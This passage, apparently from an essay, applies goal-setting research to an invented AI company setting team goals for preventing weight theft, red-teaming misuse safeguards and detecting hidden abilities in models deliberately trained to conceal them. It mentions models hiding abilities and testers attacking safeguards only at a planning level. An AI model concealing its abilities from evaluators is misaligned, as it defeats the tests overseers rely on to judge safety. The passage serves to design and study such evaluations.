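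Some researchers will object, so the company's leaders name one executive who must settle each dispute within two days. The team could also game the count by letting people share accounts, so outsiders try to copy the weights by any route they can. If they find a forgotten backup, deleting it won't change the official count, but staff who remember that the purpose is to prevent theft will delete it anyway.

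The misuse defence team spends January studying recent attacks before it receives its goal, because a performance goal helped the air-traffic trainees who had studied the rules and hurt those who hadn't. Each month, new testers attack the model with their own methods. The team can learn from those attacks afterwards but can't reuse them to measure progress, since a team that practised on a fixed list of attacks would probably improve most against those attacks.

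The safeguards must also refuse no more than 1 in 200 harmless biology questions. People with two difficult goals may quietly sacrifice one, as in the stock-picking experiment. The leaders therefore decide in advance to postpone the release if the team can't meet both.

In the final test, all three groups must need at least 40 hours. Suppose a model with weak safeguards has a 22 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. If the groups' results are independent, then

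chance of passing all three = 0.22³ ≈ 1%

Requiring three passes would also delay some good models. A good model with a 90 percent chance of passing each test would pass all three only 0.9³ ≈ 73 percent of the time, so the company would delay about one good model in four. The calculation also assumes that the groups don't share methods. If all three try the same tricks, they provide little more information than one group would.

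The alignment team has a deadline for learning more about how to detect hidden abilities in models. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, so a deadline for solving the problem would resemble the 21 percent target in the phone company simulation. If a method catches only three of ten models that colleagues have secretly trained to hide an ability, the team studies the seven it missed.

The team can meet this goal even if all four methods are poor. Finding this out would be useful, but it would also give the leaders a strong reason not to release the model. So they should treat the completed goal as information about their tests and never as evidence that the model is safe.

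The launch is the most likely source of conflict, since its team will want the same researchers and computing power in the autumn. The leaders reserve both for the alignment team until October 31 and publish the amounts, because OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team most of the computing power it had promised. The whole team is responsible for the four methods, and nobody has a personal quota. Every week, the researchers discuss what failed, and anyone can move to a colleague's method if it looks more promising.

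### Should a team's learning goal be specific?

The alignment team's goal is the most doubtful of the three, because experiments on individuals and experiments on teams have produced conflicting results about specific learning goals. In Seijts and colleagues' phone company simulation, a learning goal to find six strategies worked best for individuals. A specific learning goal also worked best in *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals* (2001), in which 96 people had to learn to draw up class schedules.

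In *Goal Setting in Teams*, however, teams that had to learn six specific things did worst. The researchers had predicted in advance that the benefit for individuals would not carry over to teams. But their task was very different from a phone company or a class schedule, and the list left out teamwork, so it is unclear whether specific learning goals are bad for teams in general or whether this was a bad list.

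To separate these explanations, researchers could give individuals and teams the same task, with either a vague learning goal or a specific one. For some teams, the specific goal would include ways of sharing information. If those teams did as well as teams with a vague goal, the list was probably the problem.

As a compromise, the invented company specifies what the team must find out and lets the team decide who does what. None of these experiments tested that combination, so it may not work. If the researchers have stopped using one another's results by April, their manager could drop the number four and ask them to learn as much as they can about detecting hidden abilities.
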